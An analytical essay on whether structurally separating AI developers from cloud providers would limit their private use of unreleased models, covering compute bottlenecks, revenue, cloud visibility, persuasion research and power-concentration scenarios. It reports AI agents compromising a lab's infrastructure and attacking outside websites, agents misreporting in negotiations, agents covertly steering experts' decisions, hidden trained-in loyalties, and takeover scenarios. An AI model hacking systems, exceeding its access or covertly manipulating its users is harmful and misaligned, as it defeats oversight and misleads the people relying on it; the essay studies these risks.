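However fast AI research goes at OpenAI and Anthropic, it depends on mostly rented hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the two developers own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Anthropic about 1.2 million.

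A defender of separation can reasonably reply that, although separation may not regulate what Marlow does with an unreleased model, Marlow would still have to rent chips for every experiment and every automated researcher. It would have to pay for them without a rich parent company, and the chips it used internally would bring in no revenue from customers. Its supplier would also have some idea of how much computing it was doing. How much this slows Marlow depends first on how much AI research needs compute.

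### Labour or experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If Marlow had a million automated researchers but no extra chips for experiments, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting, or they might design better and smaller experiments and get by with the chips they had.

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Kwa used for code and other work. Here it measures how easily research labour can replace compute. With a fixed supply of chips, enough extra labour can make up for the shortage if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, research speed has a ceiling no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they become.

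Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this objection in detail before arguing against it. With *K* for compute and *L* for labour, both equal to 1 today and equally important, the speed of research is

*Y* = (½*K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

When σ is below 1 and labour grows without limit, the speed approaches *K* × 2<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>. With today's compute, that gives these ceilings:

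| σ | Fastest possible research, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research were similar, unlimited superhuman researchers could make it only about five times as fast.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how much compute per employee rose as chips became cheaper relative to wages. It rose a great deal, which gave a σ of 2.58. On this estimate, labour can easily replace compute.

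But they got the opposite result when they counted near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the largest training runs, instead of raw compute. Suppose Marlow's research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold. It can run ten times as many experiments of the old size, but no more near-frontier ones than before. Near-frontier experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, yet companies had shifted their spending towards compute, as one would expect if labour were of little use without experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

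Whether the software feedback loop can accelerate on a fixed supply of chips depends on which of these two estimates is right. It can if σ and r are both above 1. If σ is below 1, acceleration in Whitfill and Wu's model requires each discovery to make the next so much easier that human researchers alone would eventually set off an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

Their data can't settle the matter. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at all four companies. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI has since estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if it were the same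 every year, but nobody knows whether it was.

Forethought's best argument against the bottleneck is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. When Marlow's software becomes twice as efficient, Marlow can run twice as many experiments at a given capability level on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that efficiency gains don't allow more of those because the frontier moves too. Forethought answers that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has shrunk over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

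This is strong evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed supply of chips, because total compute grew enormously in those ten years and researchers could run far more small experiments.

Forethought also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply, because they come from periods when the ratio of workers to equipment changed perhaps twofold, and they count extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. It thinks progress is unlikely to hit a ceiling below ten times today's speed, and puts σ most likely between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute would hardly limit progress until research labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. Even so, Forethought gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

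### What newer work adds

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu themselves, describe Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings as inconclusive. They avoid estimating σ and instead ask how much research effort one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings.

On their figures, multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's score. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, those 6.5 points would have to multiply research effort by at least 2.7, or about 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than the Claude model of February 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity over that period. That is a gain of about 9% a point, compounded, or less if the staff exaggerated.

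That is below the threshold, though Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. If Cotra's tenfold estimate were right and applied to the same 16 points, the return would be about 15%, though somewhat lower in practice because Anthropic's newer models score higher and labour is only one part of research effort. So the loop may be near the point of sustaining itself without extra compute, but it probably hasn't been there for most of the past two years.

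Training runs may also need more chips before better algorithms are of any use. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a handful of innovations that help more in larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. They caution against extrapolating this too far. Companies may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected ever more compute, and a company with a fixed supply would look for other kinds.

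Coordination might limit research before compute does. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that a vast number of agents is useful only if someone can divide their work and combine the results. In that case, Marlow's supplier would have less influence, because extra chips would do little for Marlow.

### What a supplier could hold back

If experiments limit research, a developer's speed depends on how much compute it has. The ceiling in Forethought's formula is proportional to *K*, so halving Marlow's compute would halve its maximum speed.

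Even if labour can replace experiments, losing chips would still slow Marlow's research, because automated researchers run on chips too. Halving its chips would halve the number of researchers it could run. But doubling its software's efficiency once would restore the old number, so the supplier would have delayed Marlow's research without capping it.

A supplier has less obvious reason to hold anything back. A separated cloud company makes its money by renting out machines, and Marlow would be one of its best customers. If one cloud company did refuse, Marlow could try others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. Extra compute was expensive, but Anthropic was able to buy it. Rijo reports that Anthropic bought about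 $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, enough to turn an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter into a loss of $567 million.

Renting compute may still restrain a developer more than owning it would. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A developer with its own data centres wouldn't need a supplier's agreement to run them. Separation therefore keeps developers dependent on suppliers only if it also forbids private clouds, which Ramzanali's bill does not do.

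A developer can easily move the compute it already has, as OpenAI did in 2026. In July, after its agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the compute it allocated to Astra-class models in these training workloads fell by another 59.2%. Its allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

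These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this compute, and that the total fell by about 2%. This was one week at one company, but the small drop makes sense because a developer pays for rented chips whether or not it uses them. A rule against using one model in research would therefore probably shift the compute to another model, not to customers. A limit on the total supply of compute would be harder to get around, but separation doesn't impose one.

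Developers can also absorb moderate losses of compute. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's new safeguards add about 20% to the compute it needs for parts of its training. OpenAI accepted this increase, which for those parts is like losing a sixth of its chips.

### The price of private use

Chips that Marlow uses for research can't serve customers at the same time. In 2024 OpenAI spent $4 billion on training and research compute and $1.8 billion on serving customers, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. In 2025 the split was roughly even. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* (2026) estimates that from August to December 2025 OpenAI spent $4 billion on compute to serve customers and earned $6 billion, or $1.50 for every dollar spent on that compute.

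Suppose Marlow rents $10 billion of compute a quarter, about what Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026 according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If it earns $1.50 for each dollar of compute that serves customers, its position looks like this before salaries and other costs:

| Share of compute serving customers | Quarterly revenue | Shortfall after paying for compute |
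|---|---|---|
| Half | $7.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| A quarter | $3.75 billion | $6.25 billion |
| None | Nothing | $10 billion |

Marlow loses $1.5 billion in sales for each $1 billion of compute it moves from customers to research, and its compute bill stays the same. The loss in sales may now be higher. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If half of its compute served customers, which is only a guess, it received $3.40 in revenue for every dollar of that compute.

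Marlow may still think research is worth it. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* presents its agents' internal research as a way to improve the models that customers depend on, which makes it an investment in later sales. If $100,000 of compute can replace $1 million in researchers' salaries, as one researcher guessed in 2025, then $1 billion of compute would do $10 billion worth of research. That is more than customers would pay for the same compute, even at $3.40 rather than $1.50 for each dollar of it.

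With no customers at all, Marlow would need someone else to cover a shortfall of $40 billion a year for compute. A company can clearly run a shortfall of that size, since OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). But The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI's revenue had just risen by nearly 50% in three months. Investors might be less willing to fund a company whose revenue was falling because it had stopped selling.

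A company with enough money doesn't need to ask them each time. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's funds at $131 billion in October. At the current compute spending of nearly $40 billion a year, that would last more than three years without any sales, or about fifteen months if spending kept growing fourfold a year. Anthropic also planned to raise more by going public. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, it intended to sell about 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. Public investors could later sell their shares in protest, but they couldn't outvote the founders.

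Marlow could avoid most of the loss by releasing a weaker model and withholding its best one. If the weaker model brought in 20% less revenue than the best one would have, Marlow would give up $1.5 billion a quarter instead of $7.5 billion.

How much Marlow gave up by withholding its best model would depend on its rivals. If Calder sold a model as good as Marlow's best, Marlow's customers could move to Calder. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% over the third quarter, which Mowshowitz partly attributes to its models comparing less well with rivals' in practical use. If Marlow's second-best model beat everything else on the market, Marlow could keep its best model to itself and lose very little revenue. The need for revenue therefore restrains a developer with a large lead, the kind people worry about most, much less than one with a small lead.

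The cost of using chips internally also depends on the state of the market. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, and in June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for models' output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. While that lasts, every chip used internally could be serving a paying customer instead. But The Information has more recently reported unsold servers and falling rental rates. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its compute commitments remain. If they left, Anthropic would be short of money but would have chips it had already paid for, and using them for research would cost almost nothing extra.

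### Losing a parent's money

Separation would affect Google DeepMind's finances most. Alphabet can pay for research out of its advertising profits, without having to persuade outside investors that an unreleased model is worth the expense. An independent DeepMind would have to sell more or raise money, so withholding a model would cost it more than it does now.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company to be separated from, but a strict ban on cross-ownership would stop their suppliers from investing in them. Amazon and Nvidia accounted for $80 billion of the $110 billion in new investment that OpenAI announced in early 2026. Other investors might replace some of that money, perhaps on worse terms.

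This could be separation's largest effect on private use, at least for a few years. A developer with less outside money has to rely more on customers, and customers want good models. It also benefits less from what Cunningham and colleagues call an economic feedback loop, in which better models bring in money that buys more compute. But the effect would fade once a developer built large reserves or a profitable business selling its second-best models.

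### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, because it bills for them. It can also measure power use and network traffic, which would probably let it tell a very large training run from a model answering users' requests. It usually can't tell what a model is working on, because contracts and encryption generally keep customers' data private, and a developer would be reluctant to rent from a company that insisted on reading its research.

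Private use is especially hard to recognise from outside because an agent doing research and a chatbot serving a customer can run on the same kind of chip. OpenAI reported in July 2026, in a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A supplier that looked only at the bill could have missed that growth. It could also have missed OpenAI moving much of Astra's compute to other models in August, because the total hardly changed.

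Separation would, however, make Google's use of compute easier to measure. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. The range is so wide partly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. If DeepMind rented compute from a separate company, an auditor could check the contracts and invoices to see how much it used, but not what it used it for.

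Even a cloud company that suspected something could do little under a strict duty to treat customers alike. An electricity company can't normally cut off a factory because it disapproves of what the factory makes. Likewise, the cloud company would need a legal ground for refusing Marlow, and keeping a model private is not illegal in itself. Legislators could write an exception for dangerous uses, but they would have to decide what counted as dangerous and how the cloud company would find out.

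In this respect, separation might even reduce scrutiny, because a powerful partner with its own interests can sometimes obstruct a developer, and a neutral supplier is not supposed to. Amazon and Google, though, would probably use anything they learned about Anthropic's operations for commercial reasons and not to protect the public.

### How separation could speed private use up

Advocates of separation want independent developers to get compute on fair terms. If they succeed, those developers will be able to do more private research as well as serve more customers. If a neutral supplier gave Marlow 20% more chips than it would otherwise have had, and experiments were the bottleneck, Marlow's maximum research speed would rise by 20%. Neutral access would therefore speed Marlow up the most if compute is the main limit on AI research.

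The chips that an integrated company now reserves for itself would still be available after separation, but Google DeepMind might get fewer of them and its rivals might get more. This could shorten the leading developer's lead and keep more developers in the race, which is some protection against a single company gaining a decisive advantage. It would also give more companies the means to automate their research, and each would have a reason to hurry.

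Any ranking of these effects is partly guesswork, but the need for money seems the strongest restraint, particularly while several developers sell models of similar quality. Dependence on rented compute would slow a developer that wanted to expand suddenly, but would have much less effect on one that already had long contracts. Cloud companies' view of their customers' activity would hardly slow private use unless another law specified what they had to look for and whom they had to tell. For an independent developer like Marlow, better access to chips could cancel out much of the restraint, and the evidence doesn't show which effect would be larger. Google DeepMind would be more likely to slow down, because it would lose both its parent's money and its first claim on Google's chips.

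## From a capability lead to wealth, strategic advantage and influence

Suppose Marlow finds the money and chips to build a model well ahead of everyone else's. To turn that lead into power over anyone, it would still have to use the model to get rich, out-plan its opponents, break into their computers, or influence voters and officials. Nearly all of this depends on people outside Marlow, such as customers, trading partners or an audience, who have some chance to notice or refuse.

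### Wealth: keeping the model and taking the profits

A developer that sells access to a model collects a fee, and its customers keep whatever profit they make with it. The developer could instead keep the model to itself and compete in its customers' markets. Some researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that AI companies know enough about other fields to do this well, though a sufficiently capable model might supply much of the missing knowledge.

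Alphabet has done something like this in drug design. In May 2024 Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published a description of AlphaFold 3, a specialised model that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, but they did not release its code. Outside scientists could use the model through a website, within limits and only for non-commercial research. Isomorphic could use it to look for drugs for itself and for paying partners.

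Isomorphic still needed those partners. In January 2024 Eli Lilly and Novartis had agreed to pay it $82.5 million up front, and up to about $2.9 billion more if the work met certain goals. A new drug also needs years of trials before a regulator will approve it. The advantage from AlphaFold 3 did not last long, because by the end of 2024 other groups had released models of similar accuracy, including Boltz-1, which anyone could use commercially.

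Trading on its own account would be quicker, since it requires no factory or clinical trial. Trading profits can finance a frontier model, as they did when the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer paid for the research of DeepSeek, which grew out of it. There seems to be no public case of a frontier developer trading using a model that nobody else has. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because trading is already a secretive business and a company with such an advantage would keep quiet about it.

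Marlow would need capital, brokers, and people willing to take the other side of its trades. A trader's own purchases push prices up, so profits don't grow in proportion to the money invested. Rival funds would also be using public models that might be nearly as good. Jane Street, one of the most profitable trading firms in the world, had net trading revenue of $20.5 billion in 2024. Anthropic now spends about that much on compute every six months. To pay for research on Anthropic's scale entirely from trading, Marlow would have to earn about twice what Jane Street did that year.

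But Marlow would know what it was about to release. In February 2026, shares in several software and data companies fell sharply after Anthropic released plug-ins that let Claude do legal and other office work. A developer could bet against such companies before a release like that. US insider-trading law mainly punishes people who trade on information they have a duty not to use, so a company that traded on its own plans might be within the law.

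*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a much more extreme outcome, in which a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI might make trillions of dollars a year and "outgrow the world", ending up with more than 99% of all resources. It calls this reasoning naive and notes many complications. Anthropic is far from that scale. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $68 billion a year, or roughly 0.06% of the world's output. To equal the rest of the world economy, that revenue would have to double nearly eleven times while nobody else grew. Reaching 99% would take more than seventeen doublings.

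If revenue kept rising by 45% a quarter, its third-quarter rate, the first eleven doublings would take about five years. But a company can't sell more than its customers can pay for, so long before then it would have to build an economy of its own, with mines, factories and power stations. It would also have to keep its monopoly throughout.

### Strategy: better forecasts, plans and bargains

Strategic use is the easiest to hide. Marlow's executives could ask the model when Calder will release its next product, which senators are undecided about a bill, or how low a price a supplier would accept, and nobody outside the company would know they had asked. The model's answers still depend on good information, some of the best of which is known only to other people. The executives also have to act on the answers, usually by dealing with somebody who can refuse.

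The best evidence concerns forecasting. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports as a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring but had been 20 points a year before that.

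Metaculus normally uses a logarithmic score. On that scale, a 20-point advantage means assigning about 22% more probability to what happens, for example 61% instead of 50%. An advantage of 0.26 points is negligible.

Marlow's rivals and regulators can use these public bots too, so Marlow would benefit only from whatever extra accuracy its private model had. If AI still gained 20 points a year, a model six months ahead would have an advantage of about ten points, equivalent to forecasting 55% instead of 50%. This would help someone making hundreds of bets, but it would rarely decide a single contest with a regulator. The gap between bots and professionals hardly changed between spring and summer, which might mean that both are approaching the limit of what anyone can predict.

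Forecasting is also only part of strategy. A planner has to think of options nobody has proposed and judge how opponents will respond. No contest like the Metaculus Cup tests this, partly because companies and governments can't replay a decision to see whether another plan would have worked better. Amodei and others expect AI to become extremely good at such work. Results in mathematics make that easier to believe, but a proof is either right or wrong, whereas a lobbying strategy may fail because of chance events.

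In negotiation, dishonesty seems to help AI agents very little. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) looked for six kinds of misconduct by AI agents that bargained with each other, including misreporting and making up reasons to hurry. Agents that misbehaved more did not earn more, and the largest positive correlation between any of these behaviours and an agent's payout was 0.03. Lying might help sometimes, but the correlation might not show it if agents lie mostly when they are losing. An honest agent could still gain by judging the other side's limits more accurately. But the other side can bring its own agent, and unless it is desperate, it can walk away.

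### Cyber power: no permission needed

Breaking into a computer system doesn't require its owner's consent. Marlow could search widely used software for flaws without leaving its own premises, then steal a rival's research or read a regulator's emails. It would need to find a flaw that nobody had fixed, turn it into a working attack, and avoid getting caught, since hacking is a serious crime almost everywhere.

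Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026, gives some idea of what a lead in cyber capabilities looks like. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

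One of Anthropic's experiments suggests why the ability to find flaws is hard to measure. Separate copies of Mythos Preview, each told where to search, found 21 flaws while generating 6.5 million tokens. A team of copies that coordinated its own search found 266 in 27 million tokens, or about three times as many per token. But about half of the team's flaws were outside the parts of the software that the separate copies searched. Inside those parts, the two methods were about equally efficient, and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The count therefore depends a lot on where the agents look and how they organise themselves, as well as on the model. A developer with plenty of compute can also search for longer.

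A seven-month lead is substantial but temporary. If the old trend continued, the best models elsewhere would have caught up by about November 2026. The advantage over any particular target can end sooner, because a flaw is useless to an attacker once someone repairs it. Anthropic helped software makers repair flaws through Project Glasswing. A developer that wanted to use its lead for attacks would have to keep the flaws it found secret, and would lose the advantage from a flaw whenever somebody else found it.

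Unreleased models can act on systems outside the company. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Pistillo and colleagues report that misaligned agents have tried to hack government websites. An executive who deliberately pointed such agents at a target could presumably do more damage. These incidents came to light, but nobody knows how many others have not.

Breaking into an institution doesn't give anyone authority over it. If Marlow disabled a ministry's computers, officials could still give orders, and they would start looking for the culprit. Stolen information is probably more useful to a company than sabotage because the victim may never notice the theft. Marlow could use it to trade, negotiate or predict what a regulator will do, so a lead in hacking would also improve its private strategy.

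### Political influence: money and lobbying

Rich companies can buy political influence without any AI. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who oppose strict regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The money came from past success and investors' hopes of future returns, and the donors didn't need an unreleased model to give it.

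A private model could make lobbying cheaper and more precise. It could read every speech a legislator has given, draft amendments in the right legal form, and find a local employer to make the case. 80,000 Hours imagines a separate campaign for each member of Congress, offering money and superhuman help with re-election, but says it isn't clear how well this would work. Legislators are used to skilled lobbyists, and opponents can use AI too. Lobbying also works best on issues that get little public attention, and AI regulation is no longer obscure.

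### What AI can do to people's opinions

Researchers have measured persuasion much more thoroughly than lobbying. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

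Ten times as much training compute made a model only about 1.6 points more persuasive. The gap was 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but differed in the later stages of OpenAI's training. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. This raised a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. So a developer with far more compute than anyone else would not automatically have far more persuasive models. Persuasion training could help it more, but outsiders can use that too.

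The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, which raised the persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so opponents can check those claims for errors.

AI now compares well with ordinary campaigning at changing people's views. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. In the first of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. The four models in that experiment ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. All four were on public sale, and the 3.6-point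 gap between the best and worst was smaller than the 5.3-point gap between the worst and the video.

People may agree with an argument and do nothing about it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether 14,779 British adults would sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The conversations that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised. Such influence would be useful to a company that wanted supporters to write to their representatives, though signing a petition takes very little effort.

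In all these experiments, people were paid to talk to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Outside a survey, a developer has to get them into that conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the only comparable test in ordinary use, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally.

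Eight weeks of the stealthy version moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued its case moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. Even with features added to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the people with the stealthy chatbot never encountered its argument. But the views of those who did moved only about 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing mention also seems to persuade weakly. People still rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

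A determined company could shift opinion more than this experiment did. Velez and colleagues used only a restrained instruction, with no training for persuasion, and their participants knew they were in a study. But they picked a subject on which opinions should be easy to change, so the effect might be smaller on abortion or immigration. Heavier persuasion is also easier to notice, as xAI found in May 2025 when Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball. Given the experiment's results, it is fairly unlikely that a developer could secretly swing a national debate through a popular chatbot, but a shift of one percentage point might decide a close election.

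### Steering people who ask for advice

AI seems to have much more influence over people who are already relying on it to make a decision. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran an Anthropic trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, in which 50 professional analysts chose, 86% of the time, the option their agent was secretly assigned to favour. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of the common assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter.

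According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working out what an advisory programme had done for the farms in a fictional cooperative. They had to choose between two defensible methods at four points, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme. A coin flip decided each time which option the agent would argue for. The agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

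Without the agent's influence, participants would have picked its option about half the time. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half said the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

The 86% covers only the four choices of method. Assigning the agent a preferred recommendation made participants 17 percentage points more likely to choose it, which is suggestive but could be due to chance in such a small trial (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices affected the estimates behind the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started, and nobody's money or job depended on the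 result. Still, the effect on the method choices is probably too large for these problems to explain.

People may follow bad advice as well. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants asked AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. They raised the share of people who preferred it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 79% to 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

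These effects are far larger than that of eight weeks of stealth persuasion, probably because everyone in these experiments had a decision to make and consulted the AI about it. A voter may never ask a chatbot about universal basic income, but a civil servant who drafts rules with an agent asks it for advice all day, often on questions with no clearly right answer. So a developer that wanted political influence might do better to bias the agents that officials use than to argue with the public.

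Marlow would have to sell officials an agent to do this. It could sell them an ordinary model and use its unreleased one to work out how to train a bias into it that auditors would miss, like the secret loyalties that Kwon and colleagues study. Marlow would then keep the capability behind its advantage inside the company and influence officials through a product on general sale.

### Two scenarios of accumulating power

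Stix and colleagues fear that power could build up unnoticed, and they describe how this might happen. A company that improves its models mainly through better software doesn't need a sudden, visible increase in hardware. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next model. They may plan to abuse it from the start, or drift into abusing it as its uses multiply. The model writes persuasive material, works out people's psychological weaknesses and runs complicated schemes, with few human helpers and little paperwork. In the worst case, the armed forces have also come to depend on AI, and the group uses its advantage to take over the government.

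The early part of this scenario is quite plausible. Nothing in the evidence on forecasting, planning or hacking suggests that outsiders would notice when a small group started using a model in these ways. The later part is harder to keep secret, because a campaign to change a population's views has to reach that population, and people noticed even a restrained chatbot. Somebody would also have to sign contracts before an army could come to depend on a company's AI. Outsiders might well see all of this but not understand it until late, particularly if each step looked like ordinary business.

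80,000 Hours describes a more political scenario. In 2029 a fictional American company, Apex AI, automates AI research, with competitors only months behind. Fearing China, the government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, the council's models predict economic collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could seize control, but they don't need to, because their systems already steer every important decision.

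Newspapers would report the council, the merger and the tax revenue. Only the bias in the advice is hidden, and the trial with the 50 analysts makes it more plausible that intelligent people would follow such advice and consider the decision their own. It is less plausible that nobody on the council would get a second opinion, so in the story every other available model is too weak to detect the bias. A government order also removes Apex's competitors, and the officials' choice of a single supplier turns a lead of a few months into a permanent position. Ownership of chips and cloud infrastructure hardly matters in either story until the merger.

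### Reasons to doubt that a lead becomes power

AI companies lack the courts, police and armies that governments have. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic, which had some of the best models in the world, responded by suing. A developer that rents its compute is more exposed to government power, because a judge could order its cloud provider to switch off the machines.

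So a company would need much more than a good model to defy a government that was united against it. But a government may be divided, may not know there is anything to stop, or may want the company's help. A company that could predict what officials would do, and that supplied the tools they worked with, might never have to defy them. The objection is therefore weaker against a company that the state depends on than against one that tries to overthrow it.

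Physical production takes time, even with very good planning. Stix and colleagues mention that an industrial advantage could gradually become an overwhelming military force, but a company would first have to build factories, buy materials and hire or replace workers. Satellites could see the construction, and suppliers would need to be paid. Making drugs and robots would be slow for the same reason. Trading, hacking and lobbying need little beyond computers and people to deal with, so a company could do a lot of harm through them long before it could manufacture weapons.

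Trading and negotiation reward whoever is better than the other side, so an equally good rival can cancel most of the advantage. AlphaFold 3, public forecasting bots and the small differences in persuasion all suggest that competitors catch up within months. But if automated research produced several years' worth of progress in a few months, a lead might be decisive before rivals caught up. Competition would also not protect the public if rivals wanted the same thing, for example if Marlow and Calder both lobbied to weaken oversight of internal models. In American politics, at least, AI companies and their backers have been spending money on opposite sides, though.

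80,000 Hours gives several reasons why power might stay distributed by default. AI's abilities in areas such as persuasion may have a low ceiling, and the feedback loop in AI research may be weak. People who have power now, including voters and the press, will try to keep it. Someone planning to seize power might also hesitate to use a model that could act against them. The organisation still considers extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems.

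The persuasion experiments support a low ceiling, at least for mass influence through ordinary chatbots, and forecasting may have one too. The evidence on hacking and on advice to experts suggests a higher one. With leads of a few months, power seems more likely than not to stay distributed, because every route to a decisive advantage includes a stage where other people could object. This depends on those people having models good enough to understand what is going on, and some reason to look.

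### What would show up in a market

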